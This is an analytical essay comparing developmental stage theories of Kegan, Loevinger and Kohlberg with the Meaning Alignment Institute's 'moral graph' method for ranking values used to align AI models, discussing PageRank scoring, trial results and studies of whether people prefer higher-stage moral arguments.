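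A form of mind is also hard to measure without the interview. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, which also rated text by language models, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) asked 83 people from 19 countries to complete 20 sentences. Three raters with basic training in Kegan's theory then placed each person at an order or between two. All three agreed on 23 people, two agreed on 52, and all three disagreed on the other eight. Their overall agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No two raters placed the same participant at the fifth order. These results suggest that a reader can't easily recognize someone's order from a page of their writing, but they don't count against the interview, which produces far more material to score.

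### Better for what?

In *The Evolving Self*, Kegan held that one way of making sense of things can be better than another, even though no person is worth more than another. He still has to explain what the later stages are better for.

In an interview on the website of the consulting firm Minds at Work, Kegan calls maturity "a relative term". When a teenager starts to put a friendship before what he wants in the moment, his parents rightly think he is growing up. But if his mother gives in to his every wish because she can't bear to disappoint him, people will think her immature, even though she is also putting a relationship first. Kegan explains that adolescents have to learn to be members of a group, while parents have to be able to set limits for someone they love.

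Kegan explains differences between societies in the same way. In a traditional society, he thinks, adults can see clear models of how a good man or woman behaves, and a socialized mind is enough to follow them. Adults in modern societies meet competing views about how to live and have to judge between them, which takes a self-authoring mind. Harkness and her colleagues defended the elders of Kokwet with a similar argument, that conventional reasoning suits a small, stable community.

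On this argument, a later form of mind is better only in a society that demands it. That makes Kegan's ranking more modest than Kohlberg's, and he does not have to say that most people in history were immature. But he also has no grounds for calling modern adults wiser than traditional ones. And meeting a society's demands is good only if the demands are good. In a dictatorship, an adult may do best by never examining what the authorities expect, but few people would call that maturity.

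Kegan's description of traditional societies is also too simple. In Edwards's Kenyan interviews, people struggled over whether a man named Daniel should pay for his nephew's schooling or his own son's, and their relatives' expectations didn't settle it. Many Druze women in Israel judged that their husbands' authority over them was unfair. People in such communities sometimes need to judge between expectations too, although the school fees in Daniel's case are a fairly modern demand.

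Kegan doesn't always keep to the relative argument. In the same interview he calls self-authorship "a huge leap forward in human maturity" and argues that each new form of mind lets a person see more and correct more distortions. If that is true, the later forms are better everywhere, even where people can manage without them. He needs an argument like this for the fifth order, because modern life can't require a self-transforming mind of every adult. Hardly anyone has one, and most people still hold jobs and bring up children. Kegan argues that to deal with problems such as climate change and threats to democracy, societies need enough people who can see the limits of their own systems. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular adult would be better off at the fifth order.

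People with later minds may see more and still choose badly, though it is usually better to be able to examine an assumption than not. Kegan credits the self-authoring mind with seeing beyond the tribe and creating ideas such as human rights, and he suggests that people with socialized minds may experience diversity as a threat. Chapman defines the fourth order only by its form, so any coherent system of principles qualifies. If Kegan's order is also defined by structure, he can't tie it to support for human rights, because a nationalist who has thought his position through would be at the fourth order, while someone who supports human rights because all her friends do would be at the third.

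### Whether self-authorship means standing apart

Gilligan complained that psychologists treat growing up as a process of separating from other people, and critics have said the same of Kegan. Ann Brooks, a professor of adult education, argued in 2000 that his theory left out the possibility of developing towards greater connection with others and reflected the rationalist values of modern universities.

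Kegan's answer depends on distinguishing orders from styles. An order is what a person is able to do, while a style is how the person prefers to do it. Some people like to work things out alone and others in conversation, and he thinks people of either style can be at any order. A self-authoring woman may consult her sisters about every important decision because she has concluded that she decides best that way. She has gained the ability to disagree with them, though she may seldom use it.

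One of Kegan's examples, which Chapman retells, supports this answer. A couple has planned a week away without the children to renew their marriage. About two months before the trip, one of them, say the husband, visits his parents, who tell him sadly how little they see of the family. With a socialized mind, he invites them along and assumes that his wife will be happy to please everyone. With a self-authoring mind, he can feel his parents' disappointment and still protect the week with his wife, which makes him a better husband. Kegan also thinks that people with a self-transforming mind can give up some control in a close relationship and let a partner see their limitations, so he doesn't treat independence as the end of development.

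This is a good reply to the charge that Kegan confuses maturity with being alone. It works less well against someone who doubts that the individual should make the final judgment. The Confucians whom Dora Shu-fang Dien described prefer to reconcile people's claims and decide together. Kegan can allow for this as a style, but only if each person could also have stood back and decided separately. A Confucian might think that this ability matters much less than Kegan thinks, or that it can make people worse at living together.

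### Loevinger, Cook-Greuter and the latest stages

Jane Loevinger, at Washington University in St. Louis, studied ego development, her term for the growth of a person's whole outlook on themselves and other people. A person at the conformist stage obeys the rules of the group and wants to belong. A conscientious person follows their own standards and can be hard on people who fall short, including themselves. An autonomous person respects other people's independence and can live with conflicts between their own needs and duties. Her sequence of stages is close to Kegan's, though she measured ego development with a written test of 36 unfinished sentences. One begins "A man's job", and trained scorers rate how the person completes it.

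Susanne Cook-Greuter added stages beyond Loevinger's autonomous stage, for people who start to question the self they have spent their lives building. *A Response to Critiques of the STAGES Developmental Model* (O'Fallon, Murray and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2013 she warned other theorists against hubris and against assuming that cultures simply evolve "upward and onward". One can accept her warning and still think that individuals pass through stages in order, since how a person grows over a lifetime doesn't determine how a society changes over centuries.

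The evidence for these latest stages is thin, as people who work on them admit. *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* (Jordan and Murray, 2020) includes an exchange of emails on the subject. Thomas Jordan, a Swedish researcher, thinks the stages involve two different abilities, handling complexity and noticing one's own thoughts and feelings without being carried away by them. He believes a person can have either ability without much of the other. A monk, for example, might watch his anger come and go but have only simple ideas about the economy. If so, it is misleading to put this kind of self-awareness at the top of a single sequence of stages. Jordan knows of only a few studies that compare the two abilities, all of them small and with methodological problems.

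Tom Murray, who works on a newer stage model called STAGES, replies that ego development happens when people apply complex thinking to themselves and let go of old ideas about who they are. In his view, complex thinking is necessary for the later stages but not sufficient. This explains the economist, who hasn't turned his intelligence on himself. The monk is harder to explain, because if Jordan is right about people like him, complex thinking isn't even necessary. Murray agrees that the evidence is insufficient. To find out, Jordan suggests giving several tests to a reasonably large group of people.

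STAGES was also the subject of a public quarrel. Terri O'Fallon scored tests by Cook-Greuter's method for six years and then developed STAGES from it, with new levels and a new way of scoring. In 2017 Cook-Greuter, the writer Ken Wilber and Beena Sharma published a critique with eleven complaints, including that O'Fallon used untested stages and promoted her model as validated too early. O'Fallon and colleagues concede that she claimed statistical support before anyone else could read a report of the research, and say she has since removed the claims from her website. They also point out that Cook-Greuter and Sharma run a competing business.

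In their defence, O'Fallon and colleagues report that her scoring closely matched Cook-Greuter's up to a level called Strategist, and that scorers agreed well with one another about the levels above it. The close match suggests that the two methods measure much the same thing in most adults. The agreement between scorers is weaker support, since they can agree because they have learned the same instructions. It doesn't show that people reach the highest levels last, or that those levels are better.

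### Whether a person is at one stage at all

Kegan claims that a person makes sense of things in a consistent way at any given time, so someone who relies on others' expectations at work will also do so at home. Loevinger thought that if stages reflect one deep structure, the different sides of a person should develop together. Wilber disagrees and counts about two dozen lines of development, such as the cognitive, the emotional and the moral, which progress fairly independently. The researcher Theo Dawson also rejects the idea of the ego as a single whole, because a person's thinking is much more complex on some subjects than on others. For example, a judge may weigh evidence well in court but accept whatever her brother says about their parents.

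Murray replies that when researchers look for separate skills in the results of sentence-completion tests, they repeatedly find a single factor, meaning that people who score high on some sentences tend to score high on the rest. But he doubts this is a complete answer, because the method could detect separate skills only if different sentences measured different skills. If every sentence mainly measures how well someone writes about themselves, the scores will rise and fall together even if the judge thinks differently in court and at her brother's table.

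The psychologists Michael Basseches and Michael Mascolo reject global stages in *Psychotherapy as a Developmental Process* (2009). They think such stages identify people's levels too imprecisely and neglect the role of relationships and culture in development. They prefer to follow particular skills as they emerge in therapy. A client might learn to hear criticism from her husband without panicking, for example, and still be unable to hear it from her father. Basseches and Mascolo keep Piaget's idea that people can progress towards more adequate knowledge. On their account, a therapist can say that the client handles her husband's criticism better than she did, but can't rank her above or below other people by general stage. A defender of Kegan could answer that a therapist still needs some picture of the whole person to understand why the same difficulty keeps returning in different relationships.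 Kegan doesn't seem to have taken the book as an attack, since he praised it on the back cover as the nearest thing psychotherapy has to a unified theory.

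## Comparing values pair by pair without a stage theory: the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman want to compare values much as Basseches and Mascolo compare a client's skills, one pair and one context at a time. They collect the comparisons in a moral graph, a network in which an arrow between two values means that participants judged one wiser than the other. They draw on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang to explain how people can make such judgments without a general scale of wisdom.

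### Taylor on correcting an error

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor argues that one can often judge the move from one moral view to another without scoring each view against a standard. He rejects the common assumption that reason can settle a moral disagreement only if there are "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one of them right. In deep disagreements nobody can find such criteria, so people conclude that moral views are just feelings.

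He takes his model from the history of science. Aristotelian physicists thought that anything moving needs something to move it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Once physicists accepted inertia, they no longer had to explain the continued motion, and they could see why their predecessors had been stuck. One can tell a convincing story in which someone learns by moving from Aristotle to Galileo, but not one in which they learn by moving back.

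People sometimes know they have improved because they know which mistake they corrected. Taylor imagines Pete, who screamed at his parents, was arrogant towards his younger siblings and always felt cheated. He vaguely believed that the eldest child deserves more. He would never have defended this belief openly, and he gave it up once he recognized it. Pete doesn't need a theory of what family members owe each other to be confident that he has grown. Taylor calls a step that improves understanding an "epistemic gain".

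This kind of argument can show only that one view is better than another. Pete's new view may still be wrong, and he may later find a third that improves on both. His case also proves nothing to someone who never shared his old belief. Kohlberg needed a highest stage to explain what the earlier stages were leading to, but Taylor can call a step an improvement without knowing where the steps end.

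It is hard to know whether a change corrected an error. Someone who joins a cult may also feel that a lifelong confusion has cleared up. Taylor's argument works if we already know that Pete used to hold the belief and that it caused his resentment. Pete's confidence is some evidence of this, but his parents and the social worker had also been encouraging him to see himself that way.

Taylor thinks reason may be unable to settle some disagreements between very different cultures, and that we can find out only by trying. But he also defends some very broad historical changes as gains, including growing respect for individuals regardless of social position. He thinks people who can see their own culture as one among many understand the human condition better than those who can't. So although Taylor doesn't start from a general ranking, a person who uses his method can end up with something close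 to one, and it would point in a direction Kohlberg would have approved of.

### Chang on more comprehensive values

Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how people can weigh considerations that seem to have nothing in common. Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between a very original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. Most people would choose the first. Chang thinks this is because originality and historical sensitivity are parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which determines how much each counts in the circumstances.

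She thinks the same is true when the considerations are further apart and the more comprehensive value has no name. In 1950, two secretaries could have compared how badly their bosses behaved and agreed that demanding sexual favours was worse than making jokes. They would have been judging by the idea of sexual harassment before anyone called it that.

Chang doesn't believe that one supreme value settles every conflict. In a companion paper, *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she considers whether to give a bonus to charity or put it in a pension. She argues that if there is a rational answer, some more comprehensive value determines it, but a different one may settle the next conflict between morality and self-interest.

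She also admits that she can't explain what makes the parts of such a value belong together. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where the pieces go. *All Things Considered* does offer a test. If a beauty contest judge who gives 90 percent of the marks for poise in a swimsuit is making a mistake, rather than just using a different formula, then there is a real value behind the contest. The test helps describe the difference, but someone who doubts that the value exists will also doubt that the judge is mistaken. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes Chang's claim that her view handles these cases better than theories without comprehensive values do.

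Chang's theory is about what makes one option better than another, and she allows that a person can choose correctly without ever thinking of the more comprehensive value. But Klingefjord and colleagues need the more comprehensive value to be one that a person can learn to choose by and describe on a card.

### From an interview to an arrow

Klingefjord and colleagues combine Taylor's and Chang's accounts. They define value A as wiser than value B in a context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. A may clarify what mattered about B, as in Taylor's account, or balance B with other important values, as in Chang's. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might learn a way of respecting people that includes knowing when to put each first.

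Participants have to judge why a person no longer needs B, as well as whether they still need it. A manager who learns to choose only by profit may find he no longer needs kindness at work, but few people would call him wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that profit neither clarifies kindness nor balances it with anything.

The procedure starts with an interview. Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The user is either a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what she should do, a parent asking about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

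Many participants begin with a rule or a political slogan. The chatbot asks what the rule is meant to protect, or asks about a time the participant lived by it or someone they admire who does. It keeps returning to what the participant paid attention to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. For example, if you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, being open is a merely instrumental criterion, while being quiet enough for an intimate conversation is something you value.

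The chatbot uses the participant's answers to write a values card, a short statement of a value as a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. The system merges two cards when they would direct people's attention to exactly the same things.

GPT-4 then looks for pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and writes a transition story about someone who moves from one to the other. The story first explains what both values were really about, then what the person came to understand, and then how the items on the first card changed. In the story about moving from discipline to curiosity, the narrator relied on routines and role models but often felt exhausted. After talking to a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading about it without needing discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting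 way to grow.

Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research organization behind the study, published a report on the trial in October 2023. The report, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes one more possible answer, that the two values are separate concerns. The researchers add an arrow to the graph if most voters agree on its direction. They leave it out if a substantial minority think it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered.

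### How PageRank picks the winners

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages by the links between them. A value scores higher if arrows lead to it from values that themselves score high. Suppose that arrows lead from discipline and from good grades to curiosity, and that one arrow leads from curiosity to understanding the child. In a simple version, each value starts with 1 point and adds 85 percent of the score of every value with an arrow to it. (A value with several outgoing arrows would divide its contribution among them.)

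| Value | Arrows received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 1 |
| Good grades | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7 |
| Understanding the child | 1 | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

Curiosity received more arrows, but the value "understanding the child" wins because people judged it wiser than a value that had been judged wiser than two others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, and so on. They hope this method finds wiser values than a popular vote would.

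The method assumes that judgments of wisdom are transitive, so that if curiosity is wiser than discipline, and understanding is wiser than curiosity, then understanding is wiser than discipline. The method's definition of "wiser" doesn't guarantee this. For example, a doctor might have a rule never to hide a diagnosis. She learns to explain everything fully, and no longer needs the rule. Later she learns to follow what each patient wants to know, and no longer needs to explain everything. She may now need her old rule again, because she may be tempted to treat a frightened patient's silence as a wish not to know. Klingefjord and colleagues think the assumption holds for at least one step, and say it needs more research.

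### Gains in wisdom and shifts of focus

People also change their values without becoming wiser. They may start to care about something else, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift of focus. Their example uses three values from the parenting question: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity is a better way to reach it. But participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. A parent who moved from one to the other would have decided that a different good mattered, and there was no further value to determine when each should come first.

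This distinction is useful, and most stage theories have no equally simple way to leave two values unranked. But whether a change is a gain depends on what the first value was for. The discipline card mentions a sense of achievement, so GPT-4 didn't invent that purpose. But the card also mentions role models and strategies, and another parent might value discipline because their son will sometimes have to do things that don't interest him. For that parent, moving to curiosity would be a shift of focus, or even a loss.

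Taylor's comparison of Aristotle and Galileo suggests that if the move to curiosity is a gain, it should be hard to write an equally convincing story about moving back. Yet it is easy to imagine someone who followed every new interest, finished nothing, and then discovered that they needed discipline to enjoy any interest for long. If participants accepted both stories, the story about moving to curiosity would show only that such a change can be a gain for some people. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report systematically comparing stories in both directions.

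### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. After merging, 85 values remained, connected by 100 arrows.

The graph is sparse. If every participant judged three stories, there were about 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The 85 values could form 3,570 pairs, so participants did not compare most of them.

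When Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values, they ignored the arrows in one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. They call the graph coherent because it had no other cycles. But a graph with so few arrows has few closed loops, and a loop is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way around. If the arrows pointed in random directions, one in four loops of three arrows would be cycles, and one in sixteen loops of five. Random arrows might therefore have produced only a handful of cycles, so finding just one is modest evidence that people's judgments were consistent.

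The voters' agreement on individual arrows is better evidence. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and that the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Klingefjord and colleagues report that about 4 percent of conflicts were unresolved. But a good deal of agreement is to be expected, because GPT-4 picked pairs in which one value might well be wiser and wrote each story to make the change sound like a gain.

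About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent gained respect for the other participants. They were judging the process alone, since nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a moral graph has consequences that some people dislike.

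Another figure of 89 percent is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. According to the main text, 89 percent of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. According to an appendix, 89 percent of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix refers back to the main text, which explains that participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their own value's position was fair.

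The 89 percent is therefore best read as a result about fairness. Someone who loses an election can think the count was fair and still prefer their own candidate. Klingefjord and colleagues also say that participants endorsed the values that others had judged wiser, and they take this as a sign that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system wiser than themselves. Participants' belief that their own value has a fair position isn't enough to show either of these things.

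Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They don't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. Some conflicts are about who has power over whom, and there may be no value that balances the two sides. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and would settle them by a vote or by giving people separate models. The graph also can't contain more wisdom than people already have, and a value that is wise for a human may be wrong for a machine in the same role, such as therapist.

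### Why the comparisons might escape stage theory

Kohlberg's critics objected that he drew up a ranking in advance and applied it to everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that they have no such ranking. An arrow from discipline to curiosity applies when a child lacks motivation, but discipline could still be wiser when a child is learning to cross the road. The graph does not score the parent or the child for moral maturity.

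The participants also supply the values and vote on the comparisons. Kohlberg's scorers had trouble with kibbutz members whose principles weren't in the manual, but with a moral graph, a kibbutz member could put her own principle on a card and other members could judge it. A later participant can always propose a wiser value, and there is no top stage that hardly anyone reaches. If most of the arrows ran from obeying rules to thinking for oneself, that would be a discovery about the participants, who might have good reasons for their judgments.

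This is a strong argument that the method has no stage theory built in, but a weaker one that no general ranking affects the results. GPT-4 writes the descriptions of the contexts and chooses which pairs to compare, so the participants don't control the whole comparison. The contexts can also be broad. "When motivation is an issue" covers both a boy's homework and an adult's interest in astronomy, though what helps one may not help the other.

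One of the trial's results also raises a doubt about how closely people tie values to contexts. Participants saw a mix of cards and chose those they considered wise for the question they had picked. They chose cards written for that question 38.2 percent of the time, and cards written for the other two questions 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because they want values that apply to new situations. The system had selected cards similar to the participant's own, so many cards from the other questions probably did fit. But participants would also produce this result if they chose whatever sounded wise in general.

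Comparing values in pairs doesn't rule this out. Essay judges with a hidden preference for length could compare essays two at a time and still always pick the longer one. Finding out whether participants do something similar requires checking which way the arrows point.

### What happened to the method

*Wise AI*, Klingefjord's funding proposal for the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposed a follow-up project lasting four to six months. It would use a language model to generate a larger moral graph, train an open-source model on that graph and have crowd workers evaluate the result. The project's final report says that the rest of the funding came from other sources, but gives no results. The institute's list of current research projects describes the work as funded and in progress.

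In the later paper *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), including Klingefjord and Lowe, argue that institutions such as companies and markets, like AI systems, need to respond to what people value. They want both to use "thick models of value", which separate values from other things that influence choices, such as addictions and passing fashions. One way to do this is to count something as a value only if the person who holds it sees it as an improvement on another value. They cite Taylor and Chang for this idea and use the moral graph as an example.

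Edelman and colleagues think such models could help distinguish people who have learned something from people manipulated by an app or an advertiser. Making that distinction requires a reliable way to recognize learning, which the moral graph also needs. They acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and that few implementations exist.

In February 2026 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* compared how Anthropic and OpenAI try to make AI systems trustworthy. It favored Anthropic's long description of the character it wants for its model Claude over the many binary rules then in OpenAI's Model Spec. A description of character may well guide a model better than rules in situations that nobody foresaw. But a company can write one without asking the public which values are wiser, so such a description doesn't replace the comparisons that the moral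 graph was meant to collect.

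## Do judgments that a value is wiser follow the order of the stages?

A stage order could shape the moral graph if Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser" amounts to "at a later stage". It could also do so if the definition is neutral but participants favour later-stage values anyway.

### What "no longer needs" shares with hierarchical integration

Klingefjord and colleagues consider one value wiser than another if a person who holds it no longer needs the other in that context. This resembles hierarchical integration, because in both the new way of thinking keeps what mattered in the old one.

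Kohlberg's move from Stage 3 to Stage 4, for instance, could appear on a moral graph as an arrow from a card about standing by one's friends to a card about being fair to everyone in a quarrel. Moving to a later stage and judging a value wiser both also require that the person has learned something about the old value, rather than simply replacing it.

Researchers agree less about who can judge such a change. Boom and colleagues rely on Piaget's idea of reflective abstraction, in which people advance by examining their own way of thinking. They infer that people should see the flaws in arguments from stages they have left but be unable to rank arguments from stages they haven't reached. Klingefjord and colleagues think participants can assess a gain in wisdom they haven't lived through, because a story explains the reasoning to them. If Boom and colleagues are right, participants should assess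 such gains well for values they have outgrown and badly for values still beyond them.

### Where the two ideas part

An arrow on the moral graph applies only in its context, but a stage theorist who ranks Stage 4 above Stage 3 does so whether the question is about homework, abortion or stolen drugs.

An arrow also doesn't imply that people learn the two values in a fixed order. A parent can value curiosity from the start without ever having cared about discipline, or can learn to value discipline only after curiosity.

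Kohlberg gives each person an overall score, but an arrow does not rank people. The parent who submits the discipline card might have submitted the winning card if they had picked the question about abortion.

The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that arrows on the moral graph should lead to more comprehensive values, not more general ones. Kohlberg's later stages tend to be more general, since they extend concern from a loved wife to strangers. A teacher's sense of when a shy pupil wants to be asked a question could count as wiser on the graph than a rule to treat all pupils alike, even though the rule covers far more cases.

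Someone could therefore accept the definition of "wiser" and find that every arrow led from principles to loyalties.

### How transitive arrows rebuild a ranking

However, the researchers also combine the arrows, treating the judgments as transitive and leaving out arrows that would create a loop.

Any network without loops can be laid out in levels, with every arrow pointing upwards. At least one value must have no arrow leading to it. Otherwise one could trace arrows backwards forever, and with only 85 values one would eventually return to a value already visited, completing a loop. The values without incoming arrows form the bottom level. Once they are removed, the remaining values without incoming arrows form the next level, and so on. This works even if the arrows point in random directions, as long as the loops have been removed. The levels in a moral graph are therefore no evidence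 that participants had levels in mind.

PageRank gives every value a number, so it ranks even values that nobody ranked. Participants found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other. But in the simplified calculation that gave curiosity a score of 2.7, a healthy family environment would score 1 if no arrows led to it. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that they mainly use the scores to find a winner for each context, and that different branches of the graph support each other rather than compete. That reply is reasonable for choosing winners. But they also suggest that developers could train a model on pairs of answers ordered by the positions of the underlying values in the graph, and that model would learn something about the lower positions too.

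The result is a ranking of values within a context, not a stage order. The rankings would resemble a stage order if they consistently favoured one kind of value over another across contexts, such as conscience over obedience. Whether they do depends on what participants prefer.

### Do people prefer higher-stage arguments?

*Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) reports that James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg found in 1969 that people rated higher-stage moral arguments as better and more convincing than lower-stage ones. In 1972 Turiel and a colleague found that Stage 5 arguments influenced Stage 4 children more than Stage 3 arguments did.

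In 1984 Lawrence Walker and two colleagues wrote that people in such experiments generally preferred arguments from above their own stage and rejected those from below it, but could accurately paraphrase arguments no more than one stage above their own. Someone at Stage 3 may therefore prefer a Stage 5 argument without being able to explain it, perhaps just because its language is more impressive. Walker's team asked people to choose between pairs of arguments from five stages and found that they still preferred the higher stages after the difficulty of the language was taken into account.

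Boom and colleagues ran a larger test in 2001. They asked participants which arguments were wise rather than which were most moral, because Dutch students rarely use the word *moreel* and it makes them think of old-fashioned rules.

Each participant sorted three sets of nine statements, taken from Kohlberg's scoring manual with slight changes. Two sets were about Heinz and one was about a promise. The researchers kept the statements in each set to roughly the same length, and found no significant correlation between a statement's stage and the complexity of its sentences. They calculated how closely each person's order matched Kohlberg's, scoring a perfect match as 1, with 0 as the score expected from random sorting.

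| Group | Participants | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian eighth-graders | 103 | .34 |
| Russian tenth-graders | 93 | .42 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | .53 |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | .59 |

No other order fitted the data better than Kohlberg's. But even in the group with the closest match, people typically placed a statement a little over two positions away from where Kohlberg would have put it. Only two of the 749 participants sorted all three sets in the same way.

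Participants agreed most about the lowest stages. Nearly everyone thinks it is simplistic to decide whether Heinz should steal by asking whether he will be punished. The Dutch students clearly distinguished the main stages up to Stage 4, but their judgments of Stages 4 and 5 did not differ significantly. The Russian pupils' judgments of Stage 3 and the stages above it did not differ significantly either. People who scored higher on a separate test of moral reasoning followed Kohlberg's order to higher stages, as Boom and colleagues had predicted from reflective abstraction.

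The psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues explain the top of the scale differently. They think that Stage 4 and Stage 5 arguments differ mainly in politics, with conservatives preferring Stage 4 and liberals Stage 5. Boom and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule this out for the higher stages, but reply that it doesn't easily explain why the pattern changes with age and with scores on the other test. That reply has some force, but the older participants were Dutch university students and the younger ones were Russian school students, so the groups differed in more than age.

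These results are less relevant to the moral graph than they first appear, because values cards leave out merely instrumental considerations, so few cards are likely to resemble Stage 1 or Stage 2. Most comparisons will be between cards that a scorer would place at Stages 3 to 5, where the sorting study gives only weak evidence of a shared order. A participant can think that fear of punishment is a childish reason and still have no general view about whether conscience is wiser than loyalty.

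### Better reasons for one's own side

Nisan and Koriat asked whether people choose the action for which they have the highest-stage reasons. They gave 49 high-school pupils aged 16 and 17 ten dilemmas and asked which of two actions was right in each. Four weeks later, the pupils read eight of the dilemmas again, this time with the person's choice included. In half of the stories, the person had chosen the action the pupil thought right, and in the other half, the opposite action. The pupils wrote the best justification they could for each choice. The scorers didn't know which choices the pupils agreed with.

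Justifications for the choice a pupil agreed with scored 336 on average, and justifications for the opposite choice scored 313. One stage is 100 points, so the gap is less than a quarter of a stage, though it was statistically significant and appeared in seven of the eight dilemmas. Pupils' scores were mostly unrelated to the actions they chose. Nisan and Koriat think this is because pupils interpret a dilemma differently, depending on their beliefs and upbringing, but each pupil then chooses the action they can defend at the highest stage.

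They also consider the explanation that people try harder to defend a choice they agree with. They argue that even then, people must be using something like Kohlberg's order to tell which reasons are better, but this doesn't quite follow. A pupil who thinks Heinz should steal the drug has probably thought more about why he should than why he shouldn't, and may have more developed reasons ready without having compared them with any others. Similarly, a lawyer who always works for tenants will argue a tenant's case better than a landlord's, but this doesn't show that she chose to represent tenants because their arguments were better.

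The same problem would arise with the moral graph. Suppose participants gave later-stage reasons for preferring curiosity to discipline. They might prefer curiosity because of those reasons, or they might have liked it first and found the reasons afterwards.

### A study that found no clear order

Some studies, but not all, have found that people's responses follow the stages. In 1978 Davison, Robbins and Swanson reported that ratings on the Defining Issues Test fitted Kohlberg's order. But their oldest group consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy, who may have learned to take principles seriously from their training rather than from growing up.

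*Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 1984) repeated the analysis with 234 people in three age groups of 78. The oldest group was mostly graduate students in education, many of whom worked in local schools. Each person rated the importance of the test's statements, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each stage, with Stage 5 divided into 5A and 5B.

If the stages form an order, people's ratings of neighbouring stages should be more alike than their ratings of distant ones. This was only partly true. Ratings of Stage 2 correlated .40 with ratings of Stage 3 and .34 with ratings of Stage 6, a small drop for stages so far apart. Hofmann and colleagues also used a statistical method to place all the stages on a single line. Stage 5B was lowest, at −3.44, below even Stage 2 at −2.56. The youngest and oldest participants had almost the same average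 position on the line (.03 and .02).

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of any specific order. A defender of Kohlberg could point out that the other five stages did come out in the predicted order, though Stages 4 and 5A were almost level. Hofmann and colleagues blamed the test rather than the theory. Their participants also rated importance, not wisdom, and someone can think it important that Heinz loves his wife without thinking this the wisest point to make. The study therefore casts doubt on whether a stage order will show up in every task more than it directly challenges what Boom and colleagues found.

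### Choosing what sounds wise

People might also prefer a statement because it sounds profound. To check for this, the Defining Issues Test includes a few statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. A statement in this style might read, "Whether the horizon of ownership can ever transcend the totality of need." A person who ranks several such statements among the most important is probably choosing by sound, and researchers discard the questionnaire if this happens too often.

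The check fits Rest and colleagues' view that people rate statements by the schemas they already have, since people who do this should rate a meaningless statement low. But it can't catch everyone who chooses statements by how they sound. A student who has learned that educated people talk about rights may rank a meaningful statement about rights first for that reason alone.

Klingefjord and colleagues don't report a similar check. Researchers could easily add one by writing a card about, say, honouring the wholeness of the unfolding moment, along with a story about someone who comes to live by it. If many participants thought this person had become wiser, their other votes would be less convincing.

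### Whom people call wise

Participants in the moral graph study assessed people in stories rather than assessing arguments, so what people look for in a wise person is also relevant to their judgments about which value is wiser.

In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) had about 2,700 people compare themselves and characters such as a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 75-year-old and a 12-year-old. Participants imagined each one facing a hard choice with no clear right answer, and said who would be more likely to think logically, care about others' feelings, and so on. They then rated how wise each character was.

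The answers fell into two broad groups. Rudnev and colleagues call the first reflective orientation, which includes thinking before acting, looking at a problem in several ways, learning from experience and controlling one's emotions. They call the second socio-emotional awareness, which includes caring about other people's feelings, considering their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong. Both correlated with higher ratings of wisdom, but the correlation was stronger for reflective orientation (.47) than for socio-emotional awareness (.23).

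When Rudnev and colleagues compared characters who seemed equally reflective, the more socio-emotionally aware ones received slightly lower wisdom ratings on average (an effect of −0.15, compared with 0.51 for reflection). For example, participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they thought the two were about equally reflective and the teacher was more aware of others. But the characters they rated wisest were high on both qualities. Awareness of others seems to make a person look wiser only if the person is already reflective.

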